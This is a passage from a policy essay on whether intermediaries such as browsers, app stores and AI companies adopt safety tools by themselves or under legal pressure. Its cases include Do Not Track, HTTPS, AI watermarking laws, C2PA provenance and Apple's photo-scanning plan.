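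Asghari's doctoral thesis, *Cybersecurity via Intermediaries* (2016), presents some of the best evidence on how such companies behave. It found that intermediaries sometimes treat security as necessary to keep their users' trust and sometimes as a cost to avoid. One of its studies estimated infection rates for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, among the customers of internet service providers in sixty countries. It used two datasets of about 150 million and 300 million internet addresses.

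Most of the hijacked machines were on the networks of well-established providers in relatively well-governed countries, so a modest number of companies could have made a big difference. Infection rates varied widely between providers, which suggests that they had a lot of choice about how hard to try. Large providers had lower rates, which Asghari attributes to automated handling of infection reports and lower costs per clean-up. Providers also made more effort when regulators were involved.

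By contrast, providers needed no persuading to adopt deep packet inspection, which lets them look inside their customers' traffic, because it solved a problem of their own. Asghari found that more than two thirds of providers used it, at least to manage bandwidth, despite unease among the public and regulators. Asghari also found that the biggest sellers of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity benefited from weaknesses in the whole system, so an intermediary may have a reason to leave a security problem alone.

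Money can also make an intermediary reluctant to be strict. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists the well-known flaws of relying on gatekeepers. They depend financially on the clients they monitor, and they may care more about escaping liability than about preventing harm. When several gatekeepers work on the same transaction, some misconduct can get past all of them. A cloud company that turns away a big AI developer loses a valuable customer, and it may reasonably assume that a competitor will take the business.

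The law can discourage an intermediary that is already willing to protect users. Zittrain describes two American cases about defamatory posts on early online services. In 1991 a court found CompuServe not liable because the court wrongly believed the company could not screen what people uploaded. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and screened posts. The rulings gave other companies a reason to stop screening, until Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling in 1996.

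Kraakman's theory therefore supports the view less than it first appears to. He recommends legal duties for gatekeepers when they lack their own reasons to act, and Heim and colleagues also want compute providers to have legal obligations. Both works make a good case that putting pressure on intermediaries is efficient, but neither shows that intermediaries will integrate safety tools without that pressure.

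### Do Not Track

The most awkward case for the view is Do Not Track, a privacy signal in web browsers. When a user turned it on, the browser added "DNT: 1" to every request, meaning that the user preferred not to be tracked. Privacy advocates proposed it in 2009, and every major browser eventually adopted it, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking. It had about as much support from intermediaries as a tool could get.

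Websites and advertisers could ignore the signal, and few cooperated. *Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) reports that 17% of Firefox users in the United States had the signal on in 2011, by Mozilla's count, but only nine companies ever made public statements about supporting it.

On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that the Do Not Track signal would be on by default in Internet Explorer 10. The same day, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, called the decision "a step backwards in consumer choice" (*"Do Not Track" Set to "On" By Default in Internet Explorer 10*, 2012). The Digital Advertising Alliance, which ran the industry's self-regulation, told members they need not honour signals "fixed by the browser manufacturers" (AdExchanger's *Do-Not-Track On by Default?*). According to The Next Web (2012), the alliance had agreed with the US government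 to respect the signal only if browsers did not turn it on by default.

In September Roy Fielding, who helped write the standard, changed Apache, a program that runs websites, to ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. In October Yahoo said it would ignore the browser's default too, saying the signal had to match "user intent", not that of "one browser creator" (IAPP's *Yahoo To Ignore Default DNT Settings* (2012)).

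*Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), the final text from the web standards organisation W3C, adopted the advertisers' position that browsers must leave the signal off unless the user chooses to turn it on. It did not require recipients of the signal to do anything about tracking, and it noted that the signal alone "does nothing to enhance a user's privacy". W3C ended its work on Do Not Track in January 2019 because too few companies had deployed it.

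Ozment and Schechter's simplified formula would have predicted a different outcome, because Microsoft moved a large share of users over at once. But the formula counts adopters without distinguishing between them. People who send the signal benefit only if the recipients respect it, and gain nothing from other people sending it. The recipients would have lost advertising revenue, so they are losers in the model, and nobody forced them to adopt.

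Microsoft's default also showed that wider adoption can make a tool less useful. Because Internet Explorer 10 turned the signal on for everyone, websites could not tell which users had chosen it, and advertisers had an excuse to ignore the signal from all of them.

### Did the browsers really use their power?

Defenders of the view can reply that the browsers never acted as gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, because they passed on a request without restricting the trackers' access. A browser could have blocked the trackers' cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer, whenever a company ignored the signal. Hils and colleagues similarly criticize the browsers for adopting Do Not Track without enough enforcement, which mostly shifted the blame to advertising companies. They also think that browser makers avoid supporting privacy signals properly when doing so might make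 the web worse to use. Google had a further reason for caution, since it makes a browser and earns most of its money from advertising.

The advertising industry's own signal was adopted much more widely. The industry created the Transparency and Consent Framework in response to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and launched it before the law took effect in May 2018. The framework records what a visitor accepts or rejects in a website's cookie banner. Hils and colleagues found 7,582 implementations on the 100,000 most popular websites in February 2021, and 684 advertising companies had registered to receive the signal.

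Websites had business reasons to take part. Google joined the second version of the framework but not the first. Among sites using the second version, 45% of those with Google's ads had already used the first, compared with 60% of those without. This suggests that Google's decision brought in sites that had previously stayed out. Quantcast, a banner supplier, gave websites a free banner and later put a warning in old banners, visible to every visitor, to make its customers upgrade. The number of Quantcast sites that had started with the old version fell by 6% during the switch.

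This is decent evidence that companies with leverage can spread a standard, though Hils and colleagues say they can't prove cause and effect. The companies that promoted the framework also wanted proof of consent because the GDPR had made it valuable, so the law deserves some of the credit. Wide adoption did not necessarily mean more privacy. Hils and colleagues estimate that people had spent at least 2,500 years clicking on Quantcast's banners since 2018, and they cite research showing that some sites record a different choice from the one the visitor made.

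Global Privacy Control, the successor to Do Not Track, is also a single code that the browser sends with each request, but it has legal force in California. It tells the website not to sell or share the user's data, which is a legal right there. *SoK* dates the signal's legal force to a 2022 settlement in which California established that ignoring it breaks state law. A Berlin court has also given Do Not Track some force by ordering LinkedIn to respect it, according to *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* (2024).

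Even so, many websites do not fully comply. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, checked sites that showed signs of selling or sharing personal data and that recorded visitors' choices in a form the researchers could read. In April 2024, only 45% of these 3,566 sites had opted the visitor out in every record they kept. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, say that compliance is improving steadily but slowly, and that California will require every browser to offer the signal from 2027. The browser lets people state their choice once instead of on every site, and the law gives websites a reason to obey it.

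That second job depends on having a browser in the middle, and Kochar and colleagues point out that AI agents may not have an equivalent. If someone asks an agent to book a trip, it may pass their name and dates to a travel agency's software, which passes them on to a hotel's. The user probably knows only the first agent. Kochar and colleagues want to build privacy choices into the protocols that agents use to exchange data, so that the choices are sent along with the data. The most common of these protocols is the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. Of the 22 technology and AI companies they audited, 16 use it in their own products.

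## The view that law and contracts decide

Browsers send Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control signals in much the same way, but California penalises websites only for ignoring Global Privacy Control, and only that signal has had much effect. People who hold the third view think this pattern is typical, and that intermediaries build in a safety tool when a law, the risk of a lawsuit or a powerful customer makes it expensive to leave out. In their view, a company's reach determines how many people it could protect but explains little about whether it will build the tool in.

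If this view is right, a company would treat the same tool differently in places where it has a legal duty and places where it doesn't. It would also do roughly what the duty requires and not much more.

### The card networks and HTTPS

In an early example, Visa and Mastercard used contracts to make online merchants adopt HTTPS. In the early 2000s, a website administrator who wanted HTTPS had to generate a cryptographic key, buy a certificate for between $20 and almost $1,000, install both and find the extra computing power. But a shop that couldn't take cards could hardly trade online, so refusing would have cost far more than complying. Ozment and Schechter report that HTTPS became common among merchants and financial institutions.

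It didn't get much further. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 server certificates, against 40 million registered names ending in .com. Even if every certificate had belonged to a different .com site, fewer than one name in 130 would have had one. Many registered names have no real website, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but HTTPS was clearly still rare.

The card networks' partial mandate covered too few sites to push HTTPS past its tipping point, and the merchants' adoption did little for anyone else, since one site's certificate doesn't protect another site. People also visit many sites they have never dealt with before, and their browsers had no secure way to learn which of those sites should be using HTTPS. Browsers tried the unencrypted version first, and nearly all sites that supported HTTPS redirected visitors from there to the encrypted one, a step that an attacker could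 tamper with. Visitors had to check for themselves that encryption was on, and most couldn't do this reliably.

Visa and Mastercard could not fix any of that, because they did not make browsers and had no contracts with people who didn't take cards. Among merchants who did take cards, the mandate worked very well. Visa and Mastercard could enforce it by cutting off a merchant's income, without first winning a court case.

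### Two laws on marking AI-generated content

A law can bind companies that no customer could pressure. On 2 August 2026, the European Union and California both began requiring AI companies to mark what their systems generate.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts separate duties on providers, who supply generative AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Providers must mark audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Deployers must label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

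The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains how to comply with the Act. Six independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The code describes itself as voluntary and says it adds no obligations to those in the Act. But companies have a good reason to sign, because the Commission offers signatories more legal certainty and less paperwork, and says future enforcement will focus on whether they keep to the code.

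California's law has changed twice since the legislature passed it in 2024 as SB 942. The original covered any generative AI system that was open to the public in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. Its maker had to do three things:

- Offer a free tool for checking whether the system had created or altered an image, video or sound file.
- Put a hidden "latent disclosure" in such files, giving the company, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier.
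- Let users add a visible label.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the start date from January to August 2026 and added duties for several kinds of intermediary. SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, then dropped the million-user threshold and the visible label. It also replaced the detection tool with a "disclosure verification tool", which another company may supply, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

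| Who must act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of generative AI in the EU | Mark audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| Deployers in the EU | Label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| Makers of generative AI open to the public in California | Put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer a free way to check it | 2 August 2026, or 30 September 2026 for those with a million users or fewer |
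| Online platforms with over two million monthly users | Detect and show information about a file's origin, and not knowingly strip it out | 1 January 2027 |
| Websites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the hidden disclosure | 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Put a hidden disclosure in recordings by default, on new devices | 1 January 2028 |

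The platforms and model hubs in the table are distribution chokepoints, and California has decided not to wait for them to volunteer.

Penalties are much larger in the EU than in California. California's fine is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately for AI companies, large platforms and camera makers. One continuous breach would cost about $1.8 million a year, unless a court counted every unmarked image as a separate violation. For the largest AI companies, that fine might be less than the cost of the engineers needed to prevent the breach. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million.

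California also requires AI companies to police their customers to some extent. Under SB 1000, a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has modified its system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, the provider must report it to the state's attorney general. In Kraakman's terms, the provider is a whistleblower. But providers have no duty to monitor licensees, so they can avoid having to report violations by not checking for them.

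### What the companies changed

The clearest effect of the EU law is on text. AI companies already had a way to mark text invisibly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed one in 2022, and Google DeepMind published a version called SynthID-Text in 2024. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of Google's method, and its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives compliance with the AI Act as the reason.

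Watermarking works because a language model often has several equally good next words. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, either "overcast" or "grey" would do, and the model normally uses a random number to choose. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine that number. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the choices it would have produced. The check is more reliable on longer passages because they contain more choices. A passage with only one right wording, such as a sum or most computer code, carries little or no mark.

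The watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, and a complete rewrite removes it. For images and other supported files, Claude attaches Content Credentials.

Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. The watermark operates inside the model, so it also covers Claude's text on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The legal duty on one company therefore affected the customers of three cloud platforms without the platforms having to build anything.

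OpenAI, by contrast, applies its own text watermark, textGrain, to ChatGPT only in the EU, and says it does so because of the AI Act. Business customers who use its models through its programming interface can turn the watermark on anywhere, but they have to do so themselves. This is a strong comparison because the company, the product and the company's reach are the same inside and outside the EU, and the obvious difference is the law.

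The reluctance to mark text elsewhere probably has more to do with customers than with running costs, since both companies report a negligible effect on speed and no loss of quality. Watermarks mostly benefit teachers, journalists and other readers, while paying customers may prefer text that nobody can trace to an AI. A company that marks text on its own risks losing those customers to a competitor, and a law that binds all the competitors reduces that risk.

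Even a company that complies may produce a mark that is hard to detect. OpenAI wrote 500 English prompts, translated them into the other 23 official EU languages, and measured how often its detector recognised watermarked text when set to give false alarms 1% of the time. The rate ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish. OpenAI raised the lower rates by strengthening the watermark. The EU code also exempts code snippets and anything shorter than about 150 English words. For now, the public can't check a suspicious essay with either company's detector, because both restrict access to approved organisations, such as research institutions.

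Images are a less clear case. OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to its images in 2024. In May 2026, about eleven weeks before the two laws took effect, it added Google's SynthID watermark and previewed a public tool for checking whether an image came from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents this as a way to help people trust what they see, and doesn't mention a legal duty until an October update about text. But a California law passed two years earlier had required a free detection tool, and OpenAI extended its own tool to audio on 31 July, two days before the deadline. The company seems to have wanted to mark images anyway, and the law may have determined when the public got a way to check them.

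### Thirteen companies and their detectors

Deadlines had much less effect on some other companies. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for the detection tools of thirteen companies that appeared to exceed California's million-user threshold. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, as well as image and video companies such as Adobe, Midjourney and Synthesia, and the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno. The investigators ran 243 tests.

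Seven of the thirteen appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image its own company's AI had made. A company should be able to recognise its own images easily, since it knows what marks it put in them.

Indicator describes the missing tools as an apparent breach of current law, which looks right for California but is less clear for the EU. Eighty-two signatories of the code had agreed to build a detector, but other providers only had to make their content detectable in some way, and older systems still had until December.

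These results come from the first weeks of the law, too early for a prosecutor to have taken a company through the courts. Some companies may also have been waiting for the rules to change. Legislators were considering SB 1000, which would replace the detection tool requirement with one that was easier to meet. They had hoped to pass it before the August deadline but missed it by about eight weeks. A company that waited until October could use another company's tool instead of building its own.

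Still, with only a statutory deadline in place, more than half of these companies lacked the required tool. Similarly, many websites still don't fully respect Global Privacy Control despite California's privacy law. The card networks did better because a merchant that ignored them could lose its ability to take payments, whereas an AI company that ignores California's law can keep operating until an official sues it and wins. The third view therefore requires both a law and a regulator who enforces it.

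The tests also show how narrowly a company can meet a legal duty. An official can easily verify that a company has published a detector, but measuring how well it works takes hundreds of tests, which in this case a publication and a non-profit ran.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

The EU has gone further on sexual deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It has also prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

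Nudification sites received over 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to a legal complaint cited in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026). The committee adds that open-source models have made the technology cheaper and easier to get.

The ban covers anyone who places such a system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it, except people who use it purely for personal, non-professional purposes. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making this material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. General image generators therefore need safeguards too, not only apps that advertise undressing people.

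Abuse detection is a job for a safety classifier, so this comes closer than the marking rules to making classifiers compulsory. The law leaves the choice of tool to the company, which could install a free classifier, train its own or use another adequate safeguard. A regulator will eventually have to decide how good a safeguard must be, which is much harder to judge than whether a file contains a signature.

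The ban, as Jarovsky quotes it, doesn't mention app stores or model hubs. An app store that lists a nudification app might still have obligations under other rules, but California's marking law is more direct because it expressly forbids model hosts from knowingly offering systems that don't comply. The ban also exempts personal use, so it doesn't cover a private person who makes such images at home with an open-weight model.

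### Do laws only copy what companies already do?

People who think intermediaries decide can reasonably reply that legislators rarely invent safety tools. HTTPS existed before Visa and Mastercard required it, and Anthropic met its European duty with a method from Google. Content Credentials also began as an industry project. Masnick (2026), who worries about the privacy of people whose files carry these credentials, writes in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* that tech companies created the standard to solve their own problems and that governments are now writing it into law. If so, the companies made the important decision when they agreed on a standard, before the law required it.

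California's legislation fits this account well. The 2025 act does not name C2PA, but it requires platforms to detect only information that follows "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body", so they can ignore marks in any other format. SB 1000's author, Senator Josh Becker, told the committee that the 2024 law did not accurately describe the leading technologies. The new law requires AI companies to use marks that work with recognised industry standards, so that platforms can read them.

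Copying can also go in other directions. According to Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the academics who led the European work on marking and detection called California's act "instrumental" in helping them define the rules. So a standard that companies had designed passed into a state law, which then helped shape the European code.

This dependence gives industry a lot of influence over what the law demands. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, called the visible labels in the 2024 act unfeasible, and the legislature removed them. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to see where something came from. Becker's own reason for removing them was that people may assume anything without a label is authentic. California's duty to add hidden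 marks also applies only as far as is technically feasible, and the companies know more than anyone else about what is feasible.

But the reply is mistaken, because companies can have a standard without using it. Google's text watermark had been public since 2024, and Google had tested it on some Gemini users without any law requiring it to. Anthropic and OpenAI could have adopted it or built their own at any time. Anthropic did so when the AI Act required it, and OpenAI still watermarks text by default only where the Act applies. OpenAI now plans to release textGrain as open-source software, so in this case a law has led a company to make a new free safety tool.

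From January 2027, California law will also require large platforms to show users the information about a file's origin in its Content Credentials. The standard's members could already do this voluntarily.

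## The view that intermediaries should not have this power

People who hold the fourth view can accept that browsers, app stores and phone makers spread safety tools faster than anyone else, but they think the drawbacks often outweigh this benefit. One company decides for everybody, its mistakes affect everybody at once, and a mechanism that blocks dangerous files or visitors can also block others. For instance, if Chrome stops trusting a certificate company, all of that company's customers can be forced to find a new supplier.

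### The film-maker's name

Content Credentials are meant to help people trust what they see. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* uses an invented scenario, which Masnick quotes at length, to show how they could expose the person filming. A documentary film-maker uses editing software that attaches credentials, because her international distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it, and by default the software adds them to every file she exports. The setting to turn this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened, and its description assumes she knows the standard. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad. She means to send it anonymously, but the file includes her name.

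Nobody in the story wants to expose her, and C2PA's rules don't require her name. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, and its guidance for software makers require only a few items.

| Information | Status |
|---|---|
| Whether somebody made the file from scratch or opened an existing one | Required |
| Whether new content came from a camera, an AI model or another source | Required |
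| A hash (a digital fingerprint) that ties the record to this exact file | Required |
| A signature and certificate, normally belonging to the software or device | Required |
| Camera details, place, thumbnail | Optional |
| The creator's name or account | Optional, through a separate extension |

C2PA removed the fields for identified people from its core standard in January 2024. The film-maker's name is added through an extension from another body, the Creator Assertions Working Group. The extension lets named people sign some or all of a file's data, according to *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025), a presentation by IPTC, the news industry's standards organisation. Some people want to be named because it helps them claim their work.

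The software maker therefore decides whether she has a real choice. In the January 2024 edition of its specification, C2PA wrote that creators and publishers "always have control" over which data a file includes. By May 2025, C2PA only "strongly encouraged" software makers to offer control over "certain provenance data". A program can ignore this advice and hide the switch without breaking any rule.

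Someone who later reuses the file in a new one can delete most of the information, but not the editing history or the hash, and the new record shows what kind of information is missing. An online repository may also hold a copy of the original credentials, which people can find using a watermark or fingerprint in the picture. C2PA recommends that creators choose whether to use these repositories and be able to delete their records.

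Leaving out the name doesn't make a creator anonymous either, because the compulsory signature needs a type of certificate that its issuer can always recognise (Paquin 2026, *Privacy for C2PA signers*). Google's Pixel 10 phones use a new certificate for every picture, so viewers can't tell that two pictures came from the same phone, but the issuer still can. Paquin imagines a news agency that doesn't want to be able to identify its own photographers, in case a government forces it to name one. A zero-knowledge proof would help, because it can show that a picture was signed with a trusted issuer's certificate without revealing which one. Paquin has built a prototype, but current checking programs can't read its output.

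WITNESS also warns that a state could collect the credentials on an activist's published photographs and map months of movements, even if no single file revealed much. A government could go further and require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry credentials, which WITNESS says would need no change to the standard. Masnick predicts that identity requirements are close to inevitable once marking is compulsory, though California's marking law so far requires details of the AI system and not of its user. In its own assessment of possible harms, C2PA (2024) lists laws that force journalists to identify themselves, and its remedy is to lobby against them.

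### Apple's photo-scanning plan

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that people upload to iCloud, its online storage service. Most technology companies that do this scan files on their own servers. Apple wanted to do the matching on the phone, so that it would learn nothing about ordinary photos. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and a longer security review by Apple (2021) describe the steps:

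1. Child safety organisations convert known abuse images into hashes that stay the same if somebody crops or recolours a picture slightly. Apple keeps only the hashes that at least two organisations, under different governments, have both supplied. It puts the encrypted list in the phone's operating system.
2. Before a photo goes to iCloud, the phone compares its hash with the list. The cryptography hides the result even from the phone, which wraps it in an encrypted "safety voucher" and uploads it with the photo.
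3. Apple's servers can't open any voucher until an account has about 30 matches. They can then open only the matching ones, each of which holds something like a low-resolution copy of the photo.
4. An Apple reviewer looks at the copies. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The user can appeal.

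Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the list and got three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a false-match rate about 30 times higher, one in a million. At that rate, someone with a million photos would expect one false match, and 30 by chance would be practically impossible. Apple promised that fewer than one account in a trillion would be wrongly flagged each year.

But this calculation covers only accidental matches. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Bugs in our Pockets*, pointed out that an attacker could alter an innocent-looking picture until it matched the list and send it to a victim. Antivirus software also scans people's devices, but it works for the owner, whereas this system would work against the owner. Their main objection was that the scanning could be expanded, since "only policy decisions" would stop a government from adding other pictures to the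 list, and a software update could let the scanner read text. Users couldn't check what was on the list, because the images behind it are illegal to possess.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined more than 90 other organisations in asking Apple to stop. They feared the system would lead to censorship and tempt democratic governments to increase surveillance. EFF also delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures.

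Apple had tried to meet these worries in advance. The rule about two governments was meant to stop any one state from slipping a political image into the list. Every iPhone would get the same list, so Apple couldn't secretly give one person a different one, and outsiders could check that the list on a phone matched the published one. But Abelson and colleagues thought the main danger was having the scanner on every phone. Apple was right that a universal system is easier to inspect, but it is also easier to turn into mass surveillance, as its critics said. The safeguards were also Apple's own rules, which it could change in a later update.

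Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and told *Wired* in December 2022 that it had dropped it, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). It gave its reasons only in August 2023, after the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, asked it to bring the plan back. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy and child safety, wrote in the reply (Apple, 2023) that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new ways in. He also wrote that scanning for one kind of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", and asked how users could know that the tool was not being used to search for political or religious material. Critics had made much the same arguments in 2021.

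His last reason was weaker. He mentioned innocent people on other platforms who had got into trouble for sharing normal pictures of their babies. That is a serious risk with software that judges whether a new picture looks like abuse, but Apple's system only looked for copies of known images, so a new baby photo would almost never match.

### Web Environment Integrity

Two years after Apple's announcement, Google met similar resistance to a plan for the web. In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would let a website check that a visitor was using a genuine, unmodified browser and device. The site would request proof from the browser, which would get a signed token from an "attester", a company able to vouch for the device. On Android phones the attester would have been Google Play. The site could then verify the token.

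The engineers wanted to help sites detect fake accounts, cheating in games and bots that pose as people viewing adverts. Many sites already do this by collecting identifying details about each visitor's device, and the engineers hoped a simple token would be better for privacy.

The makers of the browsers Firefox, Brave and Vivaldi all objected. Websites might stop working for people with unusual browsers or modified phones, and the maker of a new browser would need approval from an attester, which might be a competitor. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, added that attempts to detect non-human visitors would probably hinder search engines, web archives and tools for disabled people. Critics also suspected that Google, because of its advertising business, would eventually use the tokens against ad blockers, although the engineers said they did not intend to interfere with browser extensions.

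As a safeguard, the proposal had the browser refuse to supply a token on a small share of visits, perhaps 5 or 10%, even when nothing was wrong. A site that turned away everyone without a token would then lose genuine customers. Refusing unsigned messages blocks many legitimate ones when few people sign, and Google's engineers wanted sites that refused visitors without tokens to face the same problem permanently. But the protection would have lasted only as long as Google chose to keep it, and sites worried about fraud would have had good reason to ask for its removal.

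In November 2023 Google announced that the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. It gave little explanation beyond saying it had heard the feedback, and moved on to a narrower version for video and audio embedded in Android apps.

Apple had already released something similar, Private Access Tokens, in 2022, and met much less opposition. The tokens let Apple vouch for a device so that its owner can skip the puzzles that websites use to detect bots. Google's proposal would have been both effective and dangerous because so many people use Chrome. Far fewer people use Apple's browser, so a site that insisted on Apple's tokens would have lost most of its visitors.

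### What competition law allows

Apple and Google both backed down after criticism, but they still have the power to try again. Competition law can limit that power. The strictest such law is probably the EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since March 2024. The European Commission decides which companies count as "gatekeepers", and its list includes Apple, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

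Under the act, Apple must let people install iPhone apps and app stores from elsewhere. It can still take measures to protect the phone, but it must justify them as strictly necessary and proportionate. A gatekeeper also can't force other browsers to use its browser engine, the part that displays web pages. Apple had long required this on the iPhone and defended it on security grounds.

Apple responded by extending notarisation to iPhone apps that Europeans get from outside its App Store. This keeps a basic safety check while dropping many of the store's other rules. But a company can still use a safety check to obstruct a competitor. In July 2024 Epic Games, which was trying to open a rival app store, said that Apple had twice refused to notarise the store because its "Install" button looked too much like Apple's own. Apple approved the store soon after Epic complained publicly.

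The clearest decision about a protective tool comes from ordinary competition law. Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency has required apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it implemented the tool. The authority accepted the aim but found the method neither necessary nor proportionate. People who agreed to tracking often had to confirm it a second time, while one refusal was enough, and smaller publishers suffered most. An intermediary can therefore impose a safety tool on other companies, but it may have to show that a less burdensome version wouldn't work.

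The Commission applied a similar test under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025, when it fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It found that Apple had not shown the restrictions to be objectively necessary and proportionate. Apple appealed. American courts have been more sympathetic to the company. In 2023, in Epic's case against Apple, a federal appeals court accepted privacy and security as legitimate reasons for its ban on other app stores.

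These laws work slowly. The French decision came almost four years after Apple introduced the tool. They also protect competitors better than users. Apple's photo scanning would have applied to Apple's own storage service and shut out no rival, so competition law would probably have had little bearing on it. Competition law wouldn't help the film-maker either.

### Shared lists, overrides and audits

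Defenders of integration can reply that the company with reach doesn't have to make the decisions alone. C2PA keeps a shared list of the certificate issuers that checking programs should trust, and anyone who writes such a program can add their own list. This is a good answer to the complaint that one company decides for everyone, but it is less help to people outside C2PA, whose members include Microsoft, Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI. C2PA acknowledges in its own harms assessment that niche and open-source tools may have trouble getting onto the list. WITNESS's *Human Rights In Standards* (2025) explains that the group joined the work early to influence it, but a human rights group that takes part can't stop a software maker from choosing a bad default.

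An override, like the one Mac users have over notarisation, is a more direct protection. The film-maker had one too, but it didn't help because she didn't know there was anything to override. C2PA's assessment recommends that creators opt in and see a preview of the information before the software signs the file. If her software had followed this advice, she would have seen her name before she exported the clip. That would have solved most of her problem with little burden on anyone, provided her distributors didn't insist on the name.

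Overrides work less well when a tool protects other people from its user. Anyone could have avoided Apple's photo scanning by turning off iCloud Photos, and someone with a collection of abuse images had the best reason to do so. An override that satisfies the privacy objection therefore makes the tool much less effective.

An independent audit can catch a company that secretly changes a tool. Apple's design would have let an auditor confirm, without seeing the pictures, that the list contained only hashes supplied by organisations under two governments. Abelson and colleagues thought that a proper audit would need access to the images themselves, with legal protection for the people who examined them. Even with that access, if a government openly ordered Apple to search for something else, an auditor could only report the order, not prevent it.

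The strongest reply is that doing nothing also does harm, and is also a decision one company makes for everyone. Apple made 267 reports of child abuse material in 2023, while Google made 1.47 million and Meta more than 30.6 million, according to *West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple*, from the state Attorney General's Office. The state sued Apple in February 2026 and argues that the company chose not to use the available technology. The numbers don't show how much abuse material is on iCloud, because American law requires companies to report what they find but not to look for it, and Meta runs huge social networks. Still, it is hard to believe that a service as big as Apple's has so little. Sarah Gardner, the chief executive of the Heat Initiative, told Apple that detecting these images respects the privacy of the people abused in them, a point critics of scanning often leave out.

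WITNESS makes a similar point about Content Credentials. Its report is about surveillance, but WITNESS doesn't want anyone to abandon the standard. In WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, Jacobo Castellanos, who presented the report, calls provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and asks for safeguards while the system is still taking shape.

This reply refutes the claim that intermediaries should never build in safety tools, but the worry about governments remains, because a state can order a company to expand an existing scanner far more easily than it can order the company to invent one. Shared lists, overrides and audits offer little protection against a valid law.

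Apple's Communication Safety feature uses a classifier on the device to warn children about nude pictures. It sends no reports, and Apple never sees the pictures. By 2023 it was on by default for all child accounts. A government that wanted to use it for surveillance would have to make Apple build a way to send the results somewhere. When West Virginia sued, Apple pointed to its protections for children, but as Legal Newsline noted, the lawsuit is about abusers who use Apple's devices and services, and those protections do nothing to find them.

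## What spread web encryption: free certificates, hosting companies or browser warnings

People who think adoption depends on intermediaries often cite HTTPS as their best example. In 2015 most web pages still travelled unencrypted. Browsers then began to mark unencrypted sites "Not secure", and about five years later nearly every page people loaded was encrypted. In the same years, however, certificates became free, hosting companies switched on encryption for their customers in bulk, Google's search engine favoured encrypted sites, and many of the largest websites moved to HTTPS for reasons of their own.

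### What a site had to do before 2015

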